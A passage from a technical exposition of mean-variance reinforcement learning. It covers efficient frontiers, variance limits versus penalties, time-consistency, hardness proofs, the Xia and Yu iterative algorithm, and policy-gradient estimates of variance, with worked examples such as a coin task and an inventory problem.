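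Mixing is not always useful. The slope of the arc at its upper end is (v₂ − v₁)/(m₂ − m₁) − (m₂ − m₁), which is negative if v₂ − v₁ is less than (m₂ − m₁)². Mixtures that mostly follow the policy with the higher mean then have a lower mean and more variance than that policy, so the policy dominates them. In the selling task, variance increases with the mean along the whole of each arc between neighbouring efficient schedules. With a limit of b = 100, the best single schedule is 2, 1, 0, which has a mean of 55 and a variance of only 25. An agent that sells one lot per period in 74% of episodes and follows 2, 1, 0 in the rest has a mean of about 56.5 and a variance of 100.

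Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a one-step task to show that randomising can help under a variance limit. Action a has mean 0 and variance 0, and action b has mean 1 and variance 1. If the limit is ½, an agent that does not randomise has to choose a and gets a mean of 0. An agent that chooses b with probability p has a mean of p and a variance of p + p(1 − p) = 2p − p². This stays within the limit for p up to 1 − 1/√2, so the best mean is about 0.29. However, the limit holds only over all episodes together. In about 29% of them the agent takes a gamble whose variance is twice the limit, which may not be what the user intended.

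### A frontier that slow improvement cannot reach

Tamar and colleagues use a task with eight states to show that the set of achievable pairs may not be convex. In each of two steps, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1, and nothing else is random. A policy that does not randomise has a return of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. Any mean between these values requires randomising, and therefore some variance. If the agent chooses the reward of 1 with probability θ₁ in the first step and θ₂ in the second, the mean is 2θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 2 and the variance is

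4θ₁(1 − θ₁) + 4θ₂(1 − θ₂).

At a mean of 1, the lowest possible variance is 1, which the agent achieves by always choosing 1 in one step and tossing a fair coin in the other.

The only efficient policy here is the one that returns 2 with certainty, but an agent that improves its policy in small steps may never reach it. Suppose the agent starts with a certain return of 0 and the variance limit is ½. To reach a mean of 2 gradually, it has to pass through a mean of 1, where the variance is at least 1 and so breaks the limit. A variance penalty creates the same problem. With θ₁ = 1, raising θ₂ slightly from 0 adds 2 to the mean and 4 to the variance per unit of θ₂, so for any λ above ½ the first small step lowers the score.

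With a mean floor of c = −2, the policies in this task that return −2, 0 and 2 all satisfy the floor and have zero variance, so an agent that only minimises variance may choose the one that returns −2. To be sure of an efficient policy, the user has to break ties in favour of the higher mean.

### Efficient policies that no penalty selects

With a variance penalty, each policy's score is mean − λ × variance. On a graph of variance against mean, policies with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Maximising the score moves this line as far as possible towards higher mean and lower variance, so the optimal policies lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all achievable mean-variance pairs. A policy inside the hull is therefore not optimal for any λ, even if it is efficient.

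Consider a task with three policies: A has mean 0 and variance 0, B has mean 1 and variance 1.7, and C has mean 2 and variance 3. None of them dominates another. Their penalised scores for four values of λ are:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.4 |

B scores at least as well as A only if λ is at most 1/1.7 (about 0.59), and at least as well as C only if λ is at least 1/1.3 (about 0.77). No λ satisfies both conditions, so B is never best. C is best for λ below 2/3 and A for λ above it.

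B is efficient even if the agent may mix A and C. A fair coin toss between them gives B's mean of 1, but a variance of 1.5 + ¼ × 2² = 2.5. Within B's variance of 1.7, the best mixture of A and C has a mean of only about 0.58. At a mean of 1, the straight line between A and C has a variance of 1.5 and the arc of mixtures has a variance of 2.5. If B's variance were anywhere between these two values, B would be efficient but no λ would select it. The width of this range equals the variance that the coin toss adds, so the problem is largest when neighbouring policies have very different means. A user who tries every λ gets only A and C and might conclude that the task offers nothing in between. Minimising squared deviations around a target return of ζ = 2 would select B.

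Mixing does not help under a penalty either. The score of a mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' scores minus λp(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)², so it never exceeds the higher of those two scores. Piribauer and colleagues prove that, if rewards are never negative and the highest mean is finite, some deterministic policy is optimal for any positive λ, though it may have to depend on the reward collected so far. In the one-step task, a is optimal for λ above 1 and b for λ below 1. At λ = 1 the two actions tie, and the mixture that was best under the variance limit of ½ scores lower than either.

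Piribauer and colleagues give an example with four actions in the start state. Action α ends the episode with a return of 0. Each of the other three gives a fixed reward at every step, after which the episode ends with a fixed probability. Action γ has mean 10/3 and variance 10/9, while δ has a slightly higher mean and much more variance. Action α is best when the variance penalty λ is at least 3, δ when λ is at most 1/13, and γ in between. Action β is not optimal for any λ, because its mean and variance lie inside the convex hull.

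*A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) calls the part of the frontier that varying λ can reach the "convex efficient frontier". In its discounted-reward example, this part consists of only five points, each optimal for some value of λ.

Weighted sums can also miss good policies when variance is not one of the objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a bandit example in which maximising a weighted sum of several expected rewards fails to find every undominated option. In experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents trained with eleven different sets of weights left large gaps in the frontier. A method that keeps a set of undominated values during learning, instead of a single weighted score, found most of the frontier. An agent that may randomise can fill these gaps when the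 objectives are all expected rewards, because a mixture of two options lies on the straight line between them and is at least as good as any option behind that line. When variance is an objective, the mixture lies on an arc above the line, and B remains the better choice.

### When a limit and a penalty are interchangeable

Any policy that is optimal for some λ above zero is efficient, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher score. It is also optimal under a limit b equal to its own variance, so a user can replace the penalty with a limit once they have found the policy. A penalty can replace a limit only if the best policy under the limit lies on the boundary of the convex hull. In the selling task, the best policies under limits of 0, 25 and 125 are each optimal for a range of λ, but the mixture that is best under a limit of 100 is not optimal for any λ.

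Paternain and colleagues proved a much stronger result for limits on expected totals, such as the average energy a robot uses. If rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within all the limits, then limits and penalty weights trace out the same frontier. For any two policies, there is a third whose expected totals are the weighted averages of theirs, and the proof relies on this property. Variance lacks it because of the term p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)². The highest cost at any single step of an episode is not an expected total either, and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that limits on it can also lack an equivalent penalty.

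The duality gap measures the mismatch. For any λ, the highest value of mean − λ(variance − b) over all policies is at least as large as the best mean under the limit, because the added term is never negative for a policy that satisfies the limit. The duality gap is the lowest of these upper bounds minus the best mean under the limit. For A, B and C with b = 1.7, the lowest bound is 1.13, at λ = 2/3, and the best mean is 1, so the gap is 0.13.

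This matters for algorithms that replace a variance limit with a penalty. Liu and colleagues state the problem with a variance limit b, but maximise the penalised score mean − λ(variance − b) for a fixed λ. Kato and colleagues object that b then has no effect on training, since it only adds a constant to the score. Adjusting λ until the limit holds would not help with A, B and C. The agent chooses C for λ below 2/3, whose variance of 3 exceeds the limit of 1.7, and A for λ above 2/3, whose mean is 0. Tamar and colleagues instead penalise the square of the amount by which the variance exceeds b, which leads to the solution under the limit as the penalty weight grows.

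Even without a duality gap, a weight may fail to single out the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three places. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much time as possible in the third, so the best policy divides the time equally. If the third place gives a reward of 1 per step and the other two give rewards equal to their weights, this policy is optimal only when both weights are also 1. But then every place gives the same reward, and an agent that never leaves one place does equally well. The outcome is worse with variance, because at λ = 2/3, A and C tie, while B and every mixture of A and C score lower than both.

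Limits and penalties agree in Markowitz's portfolio problem because an investor can divide money between two investments instead of tossing a coin to choose one. If A and C are investments, putting half the money into each gives half of C's return, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 3/4. This dominates B, whose variance is 1.7. In general, the variance of a divided investment is never above the weighted average of the two variances, so no efficient point lies inside the convex hull, and every efficient point is optimal for some λ, counting the limiting case of an infinitely large penalty. An agent that must choose between whole actions cannot divide them in this way.

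## Exact planning, and why efficient policies must remember past reward

Once the user has chosen a limit or a penalty, the agent still has to find the best policy. Suppose it knows every transition probability and reward, so it only has to plan. If only the mean counts, dynamic programming solves the problem. It starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later return. This is correct because a higher mean from a later state never lowers the mean from an earlier one. The best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

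When the objective includes variance, how the agent reached a state matters. A small task from Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows this. The agent either stops at once, with a return of 0, or tosses a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. After the toss it may add a further reward of 1 or nothing, and the episode ends. The state after the toss does not include the result, so the agent has to track its running reward, the reward collected so far in the episode, to tell the two outcomes apart.

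| Plan | Return if the coin pays 0 | Return if the coin pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, no toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never add | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always add | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Add only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add only after a 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

If the variance limit is 0, an agent that cannot see its running reward has to stop. The toss alone has a variance of ¼, and a later reward that does not depend on the result cannot cancel it, even if the agent randomises. An agent that sees its running reward can add 1 only after a 0, so its total is always 1. Seeing the running reward raises the best zero-variance mean from 0 to 1. With a variance penalty of λ = 3, it raises the best score from 0.75 to 1.

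Dynamic programming can still fail when the state includes the running reward. If the coin has given a reward of 1 and the agent knows it, adding 1 raises the expected later return by 1 and creates no variance, so a calculation that works backwards will choose to add. But the agent then always adds, and the score of the whole plan falls from 1 to 0.75. The variance of the return depends on how the totals in the two branches compare, which a calculation that evaluates each branch separately cannot take into account.

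### Committing to a plan or replanning

The same example shows that a plan can be optimal at the start of an episode but not partway through. Before the toss, an agent with λ = 3 does best by planning to add 1 only after a 0. If the coin then pays 1, an agent that applies the same criterion to the rest of the episode will add 1 after all. *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) calls an optimal plan time-consistent if it remains optimal from every later time. Plans that are optimal for mean and variance are generally not time-consistent.

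An agent can either commit to its initial plan and ignore later temptations to change it, or accept that it will replan and choose its present action with that in mind. Economists model the second approach as a game between the agent's present and future selves, and call the solution an equilibrium strategy. In the coin task, an agent that replans knows it will always add after a toss, so tossing is worth 1.5 − λ/4 to it. With λ = 3 it tosses and scores 0.75. With λ = 10 tossing would score −1, so it stops and gets 0. The committed agent gets 1 with certainty in both cases.

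The difference can grow with the number of steps. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a safe bond and risky assets over several periods and cares about the mean and variance of final wealth. The committed investor aims for a target wealth that depends on initial wealth, and holds risky assets in proportion to the distance from that target, so this investor buys more after a loss and sells after a gain. The replanning investor holds an amount of risky assets that changes from period to period but does not depend on wealth.

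Their numerical example has one risky asset, which each period either gains four times the interest rate or loses the interest rate, with equal probability. They minimise the variance minus twice the mean, which is equivalent to maximising the mean minus λ = ½ times the variance. Over N periods, their formulas give the replanning investor a score 0.02N higher than holding only the bond, and the committed investor a score (1.04ᴺ − 1)/2 higher. These gains are equal for a single period. Over 10 periods, the replanning investor gains 0.20 and the committed investor 0.24, and over 50 periods they gain 1.00 and 3.05 respectively.

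The committed investor's advantage is measured before the first period. Halfway through, the replanning investor may have the better position by the same criterion. Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, conclude that such a problem generally has no solution that is optimal at all times, so research can only describe how different agents react to it. Their paper studies committed strategies. Commitment suits a company that runs the same task every day, because it experiences the variance over many complete episodes. It is harder to justify to someone who faces the task once and has already seen how the coin landed.

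Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also show that the committed plan becomes time-consistent if the planner replaces the state, such as the investor's wealth, with the probability distribution over all possible states. An action in the new problem is a rule that assigns an original action to every original state. The present distribution and the rule determine the next distribution, and the score is a function of the last distribution, so ordinary dynamic programming applies. In the coin task, the new state after the toss is "half of all runs have 1, half have 0". The planner chooses one rule for all runs, and the best rule adds 1 to the runs that have 0. The planner has no reason to change this rule when a particular coin pays 1, because its state still includes the runs that have 0.

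The reformulation gives the same policy and score as commitment without first solving an auxiliary problem. It does not change what an agent that has just received 1 would prefer for the rest of its own episode. It also takes a lot of computation, because the planner needs the best rule for every possible distribution. Xia and Yu consider the calculation intractable for this reason.

### How much of the past matters

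Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that a randomised policy based only on the time, the current state and the reward accumulated so far can achieve any pair of mean and variance that a policy with full memory of the episode's states, actions and rewards can achieve.

Any policy with full memory chooses each action in some proportion at each combination of time, state and running reward. A simpler policy that sees only this combination can choose actions at random in the same proportions. It then visits every combination as often as the original policy did, so its return, which is the final running reward, has the same probability distribution and therefore the same mean and variance. Piribauer and colleagues use the same argument for episodes of unbounded length.

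If the agent may not randomise, remembering the rest of its history can still help, because an earlier random event can replace a coin toss. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe an agent that first passes through one of two states by chance, with no reward and no later consequence. It then chooses between the safe action and the gamble from their one-step task, again under a variance limit of ½. An agent that considers only its current state and running reward must always choose the safe action, but one that remembers which state it passed through can gamble only after the less likely one, and so get the benefit of randomising.

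Keeping a running total of past reward is also useful for objectives other than variance. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds this total, called stock, to the state in planning methods that calculate whole distributions of returns, and shows that these methods can then optimise objectives they could not optimise without it.

### Why the exact problem is hard

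Tracking the running reward makes better policies possible, but the number of possible totals can be enormous. Mannor and Tsitsiklis used this to show that planning for mean and variance is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems with no known fast method, where "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

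Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether a given list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. The list 3, 5, 6 and 8 can be split this way, since 3 + 8 = 5 + 6, but 2, 3 and 7 cannot. Each list defines a task for an agent. With probability ½, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number, and in each state it chooses to receive either that number or its negative as reward. For 3, 5, 6 and 8, it can choose +3, −5, −6 and +8, so the return is always 0 and the variance is 0. If no equal split exists, the return can't be 0 when the episode continues, so every policy has some variance.

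A fast algorithm for deciding whether a policy with variance 0 exists would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly. This holds whether or not the agent may randomise, and however much it remembers. The only random event in the task is the initial toss, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of choices.

The problem is harder still for an agent that sees only the time and its current state. For this case, Mannor and Tsitsiklis use 3-satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which one must decide whether a single assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them must hold.

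In the task, the episode either ends immediately with a return of 0 or moves to a randomly chosen clause. The agent picks one of the clause's three conditions, receives 1 if the condition requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires it to be false, and then moves to that variable's state. There it chooses a last reward of 1 or −1. For the variance to be 0, this last reward must always cancel the previous one. An agent that cannot see its running reward therefore needs one choice per variable that works for every clause it may arrive from, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. So such an agent has a policy with variance 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

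All rewards in this task are −1, 0 or 1, so the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when the numbers involved are small. The task is trivial for an agent that sees its running reward, because it only has to choose the opposite of what it has collected. An agent without this information has fewer policies to choose from, but finding the best one is harder.

### Algorithms that work when rewards are small whole numbers

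The subset-sum proof needs large numbers. Thirty numbers have about a billion combinations of signs, but if none of the numbers exceeds 100, the running total is always between −3,000 and 3,000 and takes at most 6,001 values. A planner can therefore use a table of running totals instead of checking every combination. In general, if rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and the episode has T steps, each state has at most 2KT + 1 possible running totals. Algorithms whose running time grows as a polynomial in K are called pseudopolynomial. They are fast for small rewards and slow for large ones, since a K with only 20 digits is at least 10¹⁹.

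Mannor and Tsitsiklis build such algorithms on linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities that a policy is in a given state with a given running total and takes a given action. The mean and second moment of the return are linear in these probabilities, but the variance is not. For a given mean m and variance v, the algorithm therefore checks, exactly and in pseudopolynomial time, whether any policy has mean m and second moment v + m².

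A related method works backwards through the episode and keeps, for each state and running total, the set of all pairs of mean and second moment that the agent can still reach. In the coin task, an agent whose coin paid 0 can end with 0 or 1, which gives the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the coin paid 1, it can end with 1 or 2, which gives (1, 1) and (2, 4). Averaging one pair from each branch gives the four plans with a toss:

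- (0.5, 0.5) for never adding
- (1, 1) for adding only after a 0
- (1, 2) for adding only after a 1
- (1.5, 2.5) for always adding

Subtracting the squared means gives the variances in the table, 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.25. Because the method keeps every achievable pair until the end, it does not discard the plan that adds no reward after a reward of 1. The number of corners of these sets may grow exponentially with episode length, but a planner can simplify the sets at each step if a small error is acceptable.

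To find the lowest variance for a mean of at least c, Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of possible means into slots of width δ. For each slot, they use linear programming to find the smallest second moment, then subtract the square of the slot's upper end to estimate the variance. Suppose rewards lie between −K and K and an episode has T steps. The lowest estimate is never above the true minimum, and it is at most 3δKT below the minimum for a slightly lower floor on the mean. With K = 1, T = 10 and δ = 0.01, this error is at most 0.3, and the method solves about 2,000 linear programs. Rewards that are not whole numbers can first be rounded down to multiples of a small unit.

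They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can find the exact best mean under a variance limit. The problem is difficult because the set of achievable mean and variance pairs need not be convex. If the limit is 0, however, the exact problem becomes a simple game. For each whole number k, the planner works backward from the end of the episode to check whether the agent can force a total reward of k even if an opponent chooses every random outcome.

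### Episodes without a longest length

If an episode can go on for any number of steps, the running total of reward has no upper bound, and a table of totals may need infinitely many rows. Piribauer and colleagues solved this problem for the score mean − λ × variance, provided that rewards are non-negative whole numbers and the highest mean is finite. They proved that once the running total passes a certain value, the saturation point, an optimal policy minimizes its expected further reward. Among the policies that do this, it can follow the one with the lowest variance, which needs no memory. The deterministic optimal policy therefore needs only finite memory, to count reward up to the saturation point.

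The saturation point exists because the variance penalty for additional reward grows with the total already collected. Raising a return from w to w + 1 adds 1 to the reward but changes the squared distance from the mean m by 2(w − m) + 1. For all large enough w, λ times this change exceeds 1.

In one example, the agent tosses a fair coin until the first tail and receives 1 for each head. It may then take one extra unit. Suppose it does so only if it has fewer than k. With λ = 1, the mean-variance scores for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 0.25, 0.5625 and about 0.516. The best of these policies is k = 2, which takes the extra unit only if the agent has 0 or 1.

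The general formula for the saturation point is far more conservative. For a task with ten states, a smallest transition probability of ½ and a largest reward of 1, it gives at least 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240. The number of combinations of state and running total of reward that a planner has to consider can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Piribauer and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether any policy's score reaches a given threshold. This is stronger than NP-hardness, because EXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an agent can make its return equal a given number in every episode. It adds an initial coin toss that, with probability ½, ends the episode with that number as its return. With a large enough λ, the best score reaches the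 number only if the agent can also hit it exactly whenever the episode continues.

In the other direction, they showed that the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. They also showed that a computer can calculate an optimal policy with an exponential amount of memory. It remained open whether exponential time is enough to find the solution, because the calculation leads to a huge system of quadratic inequalities, which are much harder to solve than linear ones. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, a saturation point may not exist, since an agent with a high running reward may lose it later.

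Piribauer and colleagues can find the lowest variance among all policies with the highest mean in polynomial time, even when episodes have unbounded length and rewards can be negative. They first calculate the highest mean J(x) from every state x and discard all actions that do not achieve it. Every remaining policy has the same mean from each state, so the variance is the expected sum of the squared temporal-difference errors, r + J(y) − J(x), where r is the reward and y is the next state. Minimising this sum is an ordinary shortest-path problem, and the resulting policy is deterministic and needs no memory. The method finds only the highest-mean end of the efficient frontier.

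### Guessing the mean and correcting the guess

For a positive variance penalty and a fixed number of steps T, Xia and Yu developed a method that uses ordinary dynamic programming. It relies on the fact that the average squared distance of R from a number y is smallest when y is the mean of R, where it equals the variance. Hence

mean − λ × variance = the maximum over y of E[R − λ(R − y)²].

The planner can therefore optimize the policy and y together. For a fixed y, the expression in brackets depends only on the return of a single episode, so the score of one branch no longer depends on the others. In effect, y is a guess at the mean that serves as a target for the return, and the target changes when the planner revises the guess.

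The squared term still depends on the total, so the state has to include the remaining gap g between the guess and the running reward. The gap starts at y and falls by the reward at each step, so at the end it equals y − R. The agent receives its ordinary rewards and then pays a final cost of λg². With V(x, g) for the best expected score from state x and gap g at step t, and V′ for the same quantity one step later, dynamic programming calculates

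V(x, g) = max over actions a of r(x, a) + Σ P(x′|x, a) V′(x′, g − r(x, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The calculation starts from −λg² at the end of the episode. If rewards are random, the average on the right also covers the reward.

The algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. Start with any policy and set y to its mean return.
2. Find the best policy for this y by dynamic programming, with the gap in the state.
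3. Set y to the mean return of the new policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy no longer changes.

The score never falls from one round to the next. At the start of a round, y is the mean of the current policy, so the expression with y equals that policy's true score. The best policy for this y gives the expression at least as high a value. Resetting y to the new policy's mean cannot lower the expression, and it then equals the new policy's true score. If states and actions are finite, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

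In the coin task with λ = 3, an agent that starts with the plan of always adding 1 has a mean return of 1.5, so y = 1.5. If the coin pays 0, the gap is 1.5. Adding 1 then scores 1 − 3 × 0.5² = 0.25, and adding nothing scores −3 × 1.5² = −6.75. If the coin pays 1, the gap is 0.5. Adding 1 then scores 1 − 3 × (−0.5)² = 0.25, and adding nothing scores −3 × 0.5² = −0.75. The agent therefore adds 1 in both cases. It also still tosses the coin, because stopping scores −6.75. The plan does not change, so the algorithm ends with a mean-variance score of 0.75, although adding 1 only after a 0 would score 1.

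Solving the task for every guess shows why. After the toss, adding 1 is better whenever the gap is at least 1/3. The best plan changes at guesses of 1/3 and 4/3, which Xia and Yu call break points.

| Guess y | Best plan for this guess | Score with this guess | Mean of the plan | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | stop | −3y² | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 4/3 | add only after a 0 | 1 − 3(y − 1)² | 1 | 1 |
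| 4/3 to 2 | always add | 0.75 − 3(y − 1.5)² | 1.5 | 0.75 |

As a function of y, the best score consists of three arcs, each with a peak. The algorithm moves to the peak of the arc on which it starts. It reaches the best plan if it starts from never adding, whose mean of 0.5 lies on the middle arc, but ends at a lower peak if it starts from stopping or always adding. Xia and Yu prove that in general the best score consists of finitely many such arcs and that the algorithm ends at a local peak. If the final guess falls on a break point, where two policies tie, the algorithm switches to the other policy if that leads to a better score.

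The final policy is also provably a local optimum in the space of mixtures, so mixing in a small amount of another policy cannot improve it. In the coin task, suppose the agent replaces "always add" with "add only after a 0" in a fraction q of episodes. The score becomes 0.75 − 0.5q + 0.75q², which is below 0.75 for 0 < q < 2/3.

The loss from being stuck can be large. The algorithm can get stuck at "always add" for every positive λ, because after a 1 the gap of 0.5 is always enough to justify adding. "Always add" scores 1.5 − λ/4, and adding only after a 0 scores 1. The loss is therefore λ/4 − 0.5 for any λ above 2. With λ = 10, the algorithm can end with a score of −1, which is worse than not tossing.

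Xia and Yu give conditions under which the algorithm always finds the best policy. States and actions must be continuous and drawn from convex sets, and the next state and the reward must depend linearly on both, though the coefficients may be random. The coin task violates these conditions because the agent can add only 0 or 1. If the toss is compulsory and the agent may instead add any amount from 0 to 1, then with a guess of 1.5 for the mean it adds 1 after a 0 but only 2/3 after a 1, which lowers the mean to about 1.33. The mean falls to 1.25 and then about 1.21 in the next two rounds, and approaches 7/6. The final plan adds 1 after a 0 and 1/3 after a 1, and its score of about 1.08 is the highest possible.

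The hardness results still apply to this method. The table of gaps can become as large as the table of running totals, and it may grow exponentially with the number of steps when rewards are not whole numbers. The algorithm reduces the search over y by solving the planning problem for a few guesses of y instead of a fine grid.

### Results for portfolios, queues and inventories

Xia and Yu tested the algorithm on three problems, including investment over several periods. In that problem the linearity conditions hold, and current wealth already includes all past gains, so the planner does not need to add the gap to the state. The method gives the same formula for the optimal policy that Li and Ng found in 2000 with a technique specific to portfolios. Xia and Yu's example has four periods, an initial wealth of 1, λ = 2, three risky assets and a safe asset that returns 4% per period. They started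 the algorithm from guesses of 2, 5, 10, 12 and 20, and all five runs converged to a mean final wealth of about 10.1. They report a score of 5.78, slightly above the 5.66 that their formula gives.

These gains depend on unlimited borrowing. Under their formula for the optimal policy, the investor puts about 26 times the initial wealth into risky assets in the first period. No real lender would allow this, and a limit on borrowing would change the optimal policy.

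In the queueing problem, costs depend on the server's speed and the work still waiting. In each of four periods, new work arrives with probability ½, and the server chooses a speed between 0 and 1. For initial workloads of 4, 5 and 6, the queue never becomes empty or full, so the linearity conditions hold. A search over a fine grid of guesses confirmed that the algorithm reached the global optimum from every starting guess tested. The mean total costs were 16.59, 20.59 and 24.59. They increase by 4 per unit of initial workload, consistent with a theorem that the best guess is linear in the starting state when these conditions hold. In such problems, a planner can run the algorithm for two starting states and use the results to calculate the best guess for all others.

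The inventory problem does not meet the conditions, because stock and orders are whole numbers. A manager with room for 10 units decides how many to order in each of ten periods, before a random demand of 0 to 10 units arrives. Each unit of demand brings in 4, and the manager pays 2 per unit ordered, 1 per unit left over and 3 per unit short. With λ = 2, the grid search found these optimal policies:

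| Starting stock | Mean | Variance | Mean − 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 67.35 | −80.3 |
| 1 | 57.2 | 68.1 | −79.0 |
| 5 | 67.0 | 81.45 | −95.9 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 131.65 | −189.3 |

A larger starting stock raises the mean, but it raises the variance so much more that, by this criterion, a manager with 10 units would do better to give away 9.

For starting stocks of 0 to 4, the algorithm found the best policy from all five starting guesses. For 5 to 10, some guesses led to a local optimum. These local optima scored close to the best policy, and Xia and Yu suggest that a local optimum may often be good enough in practice. A starting guess of 500, more than any policy could earn, led to the best policy for every starting stock. Starting from a high guess is not a safe rule for other tasks, since in the coin task with λ = 3 every starting guess above 4/3 leads to the plan that always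 adds.

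## Learning from sampled episodes

An agent without a model of the task can still run episodes and improve its policy a little after each one. Tamar and colleagues took this approach because exact planning is hard, and their algorithm searches only for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

Policy gradient methods describe a policy by a list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. For example, each state may have one parameter per action, and the policy chooses actions with higher parameters more often. The gradient of an objective, written ∇, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. The agent estimates the gradient from sampled episodes and moves θ a small step in that direction.

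### Gradients of the mean, second moment and variance

The mean return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability P times its return R. Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the return of any given episode, so ∇E[R] is the sum of R∇P. The agent cannot run every possible episode. But ∇P equals P × ∇log P, which turns the sum into an average over the episodes that the policy generates:

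∇E[R] = E[Rz], with z = ∇log P.

The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so z is the sum of the gradients of log π(a|x) over the steps of the episode, where π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x. The agent can therefore compute z without knowing the transition probabilities. Moving θ along z makes the episode more likely, and the factor R gives episodes with high returns more influence. This is the likelihood-ratio method, and REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that uses it.

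The derivation uses only the fact that θ does not change the return of a given episode, so it also holds for the squared return: ∇E[R²] = E[R²z]. The variance is E[R²] − J², where J is the mean return from the start state. Its gradient, as Tamar and colleagues give it, is therefore

∇Var(R) = E[R²z] − 2J E[Rz].

In the one-step task, the safe action pays 0 and the gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. The agent gambles with probability p, its only parameter. Then z is 1/p after a gamble and −1/(1 − p) after the safe action. The average of Rz is p × ½ × 2 × 1/p = 1, and the average of R²z is p × ½ × 4 × 1/p = 2. The mean is p, so the formula gives a slope of 2 − 2p for the variance. The variance is 2p − p², whose derivative is also 2 − 2p.

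### Why one episode is not enough

The formula multiplies J by ∇J, and the agent has to estimate both. An unbiased estimate of the product needs one episode for J and an independent one for ∇J, a requirement known as the double sampling problem. A simpler example shows why independence matters. If R is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the square of its mean is 1. Squaring a single sample gives 0 or 4, which averages 2. Multiplying two independent samples gives 4 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.

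An agent that uses the same episode to estimate both factors can move in the wrong direction. Its estimate of the variance gradient is R²z − 2R × Rz = −R²z, which on average is minus the gradient of the second moment. In the one-step task at p = ½, the estimated slope averages −2 while the true slope is +1, so an agent trying to reduce its variance would gamble more often.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Liu and colleagues write that an unbiased estimate requires a simulator that can produce at least two next states for each state and action. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, reply that the problem disappears if the agent can run several episodes. They are right for episodic tasks, because episodes run under the same policy are independent samples, but each update then needs at least two episodes.

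The agent can estimate J by the average return of a batch of n episodes. Each episode then appears in both factors, which causes a bias proportional to 1/n. In the one-step task with p = ½ and ten episodes, the estimated slope of the variance averages 0.7 instead of 1. The agent can remove the bias by pairing each episode with the average return of the other n − 1 episodes. Luo and colleagues use this method for another measure of spread, the Gini deviation, and it also works for variance.

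### Noise from the squared return

Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy. The factor that multiplies z in the variance gradient is R² − 2JR, which equals (R − J)² − J². In the selling task, a policy that nearly always sells one lot per period has a mean return of about 57, with individual returns of 42, 52, 62 or 72. The factor is then about −3,024 or −3,224 in every episode, while the informative part, (R − J)², is only 225 or 25.

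The term −J² contributes nothing on average. The probabilities of all episodes always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and z therefore averages 0. Dropping the term gives

∇Var(R) = E[(R − J)²z],

which has the same average and much less noise. Subtracting a constant in this way is called using a baseline. For the gradient of the mean, Luo and colleagues describe a baseline that subtracts the mean return of each state.

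Outlying returns are still a problem because deviations are squared, so an episode ten standard deviations from the mean counts a hundred times as much as an episode one standard deviation away. Luo and colleagues attribute unstable training to the squared return, and note that shrinking all rewards does not fix this because it changes the trade-off between mean and variance. Raising λ to match restores the trade-off, but shrinking the rewards then only amounts to using a smaller step size.

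### Fast estimates and a slow policy

Tamar and colleagues update the policy after every episode and still avoid the bias. They start from the problem with a variance limit b, and maximise

J − κ × max(0, V − b)²,

where V is the variance of the return from the start state. The penalty weight κ (which they write as λ) applies to the squared excess over the limit. After an episode with return R, the agent makes three updates, using on the right-hand side the estimates from before the episode:

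1. Ĵ ← Ĵ + α(R − Ĵ)
2. V̂ ← V̂ + α(R² − Ĵ² − V̂)
3. θ ← θ + β[R − 2κ max(0, V̂ − b)(R² − 2ĴR)]z
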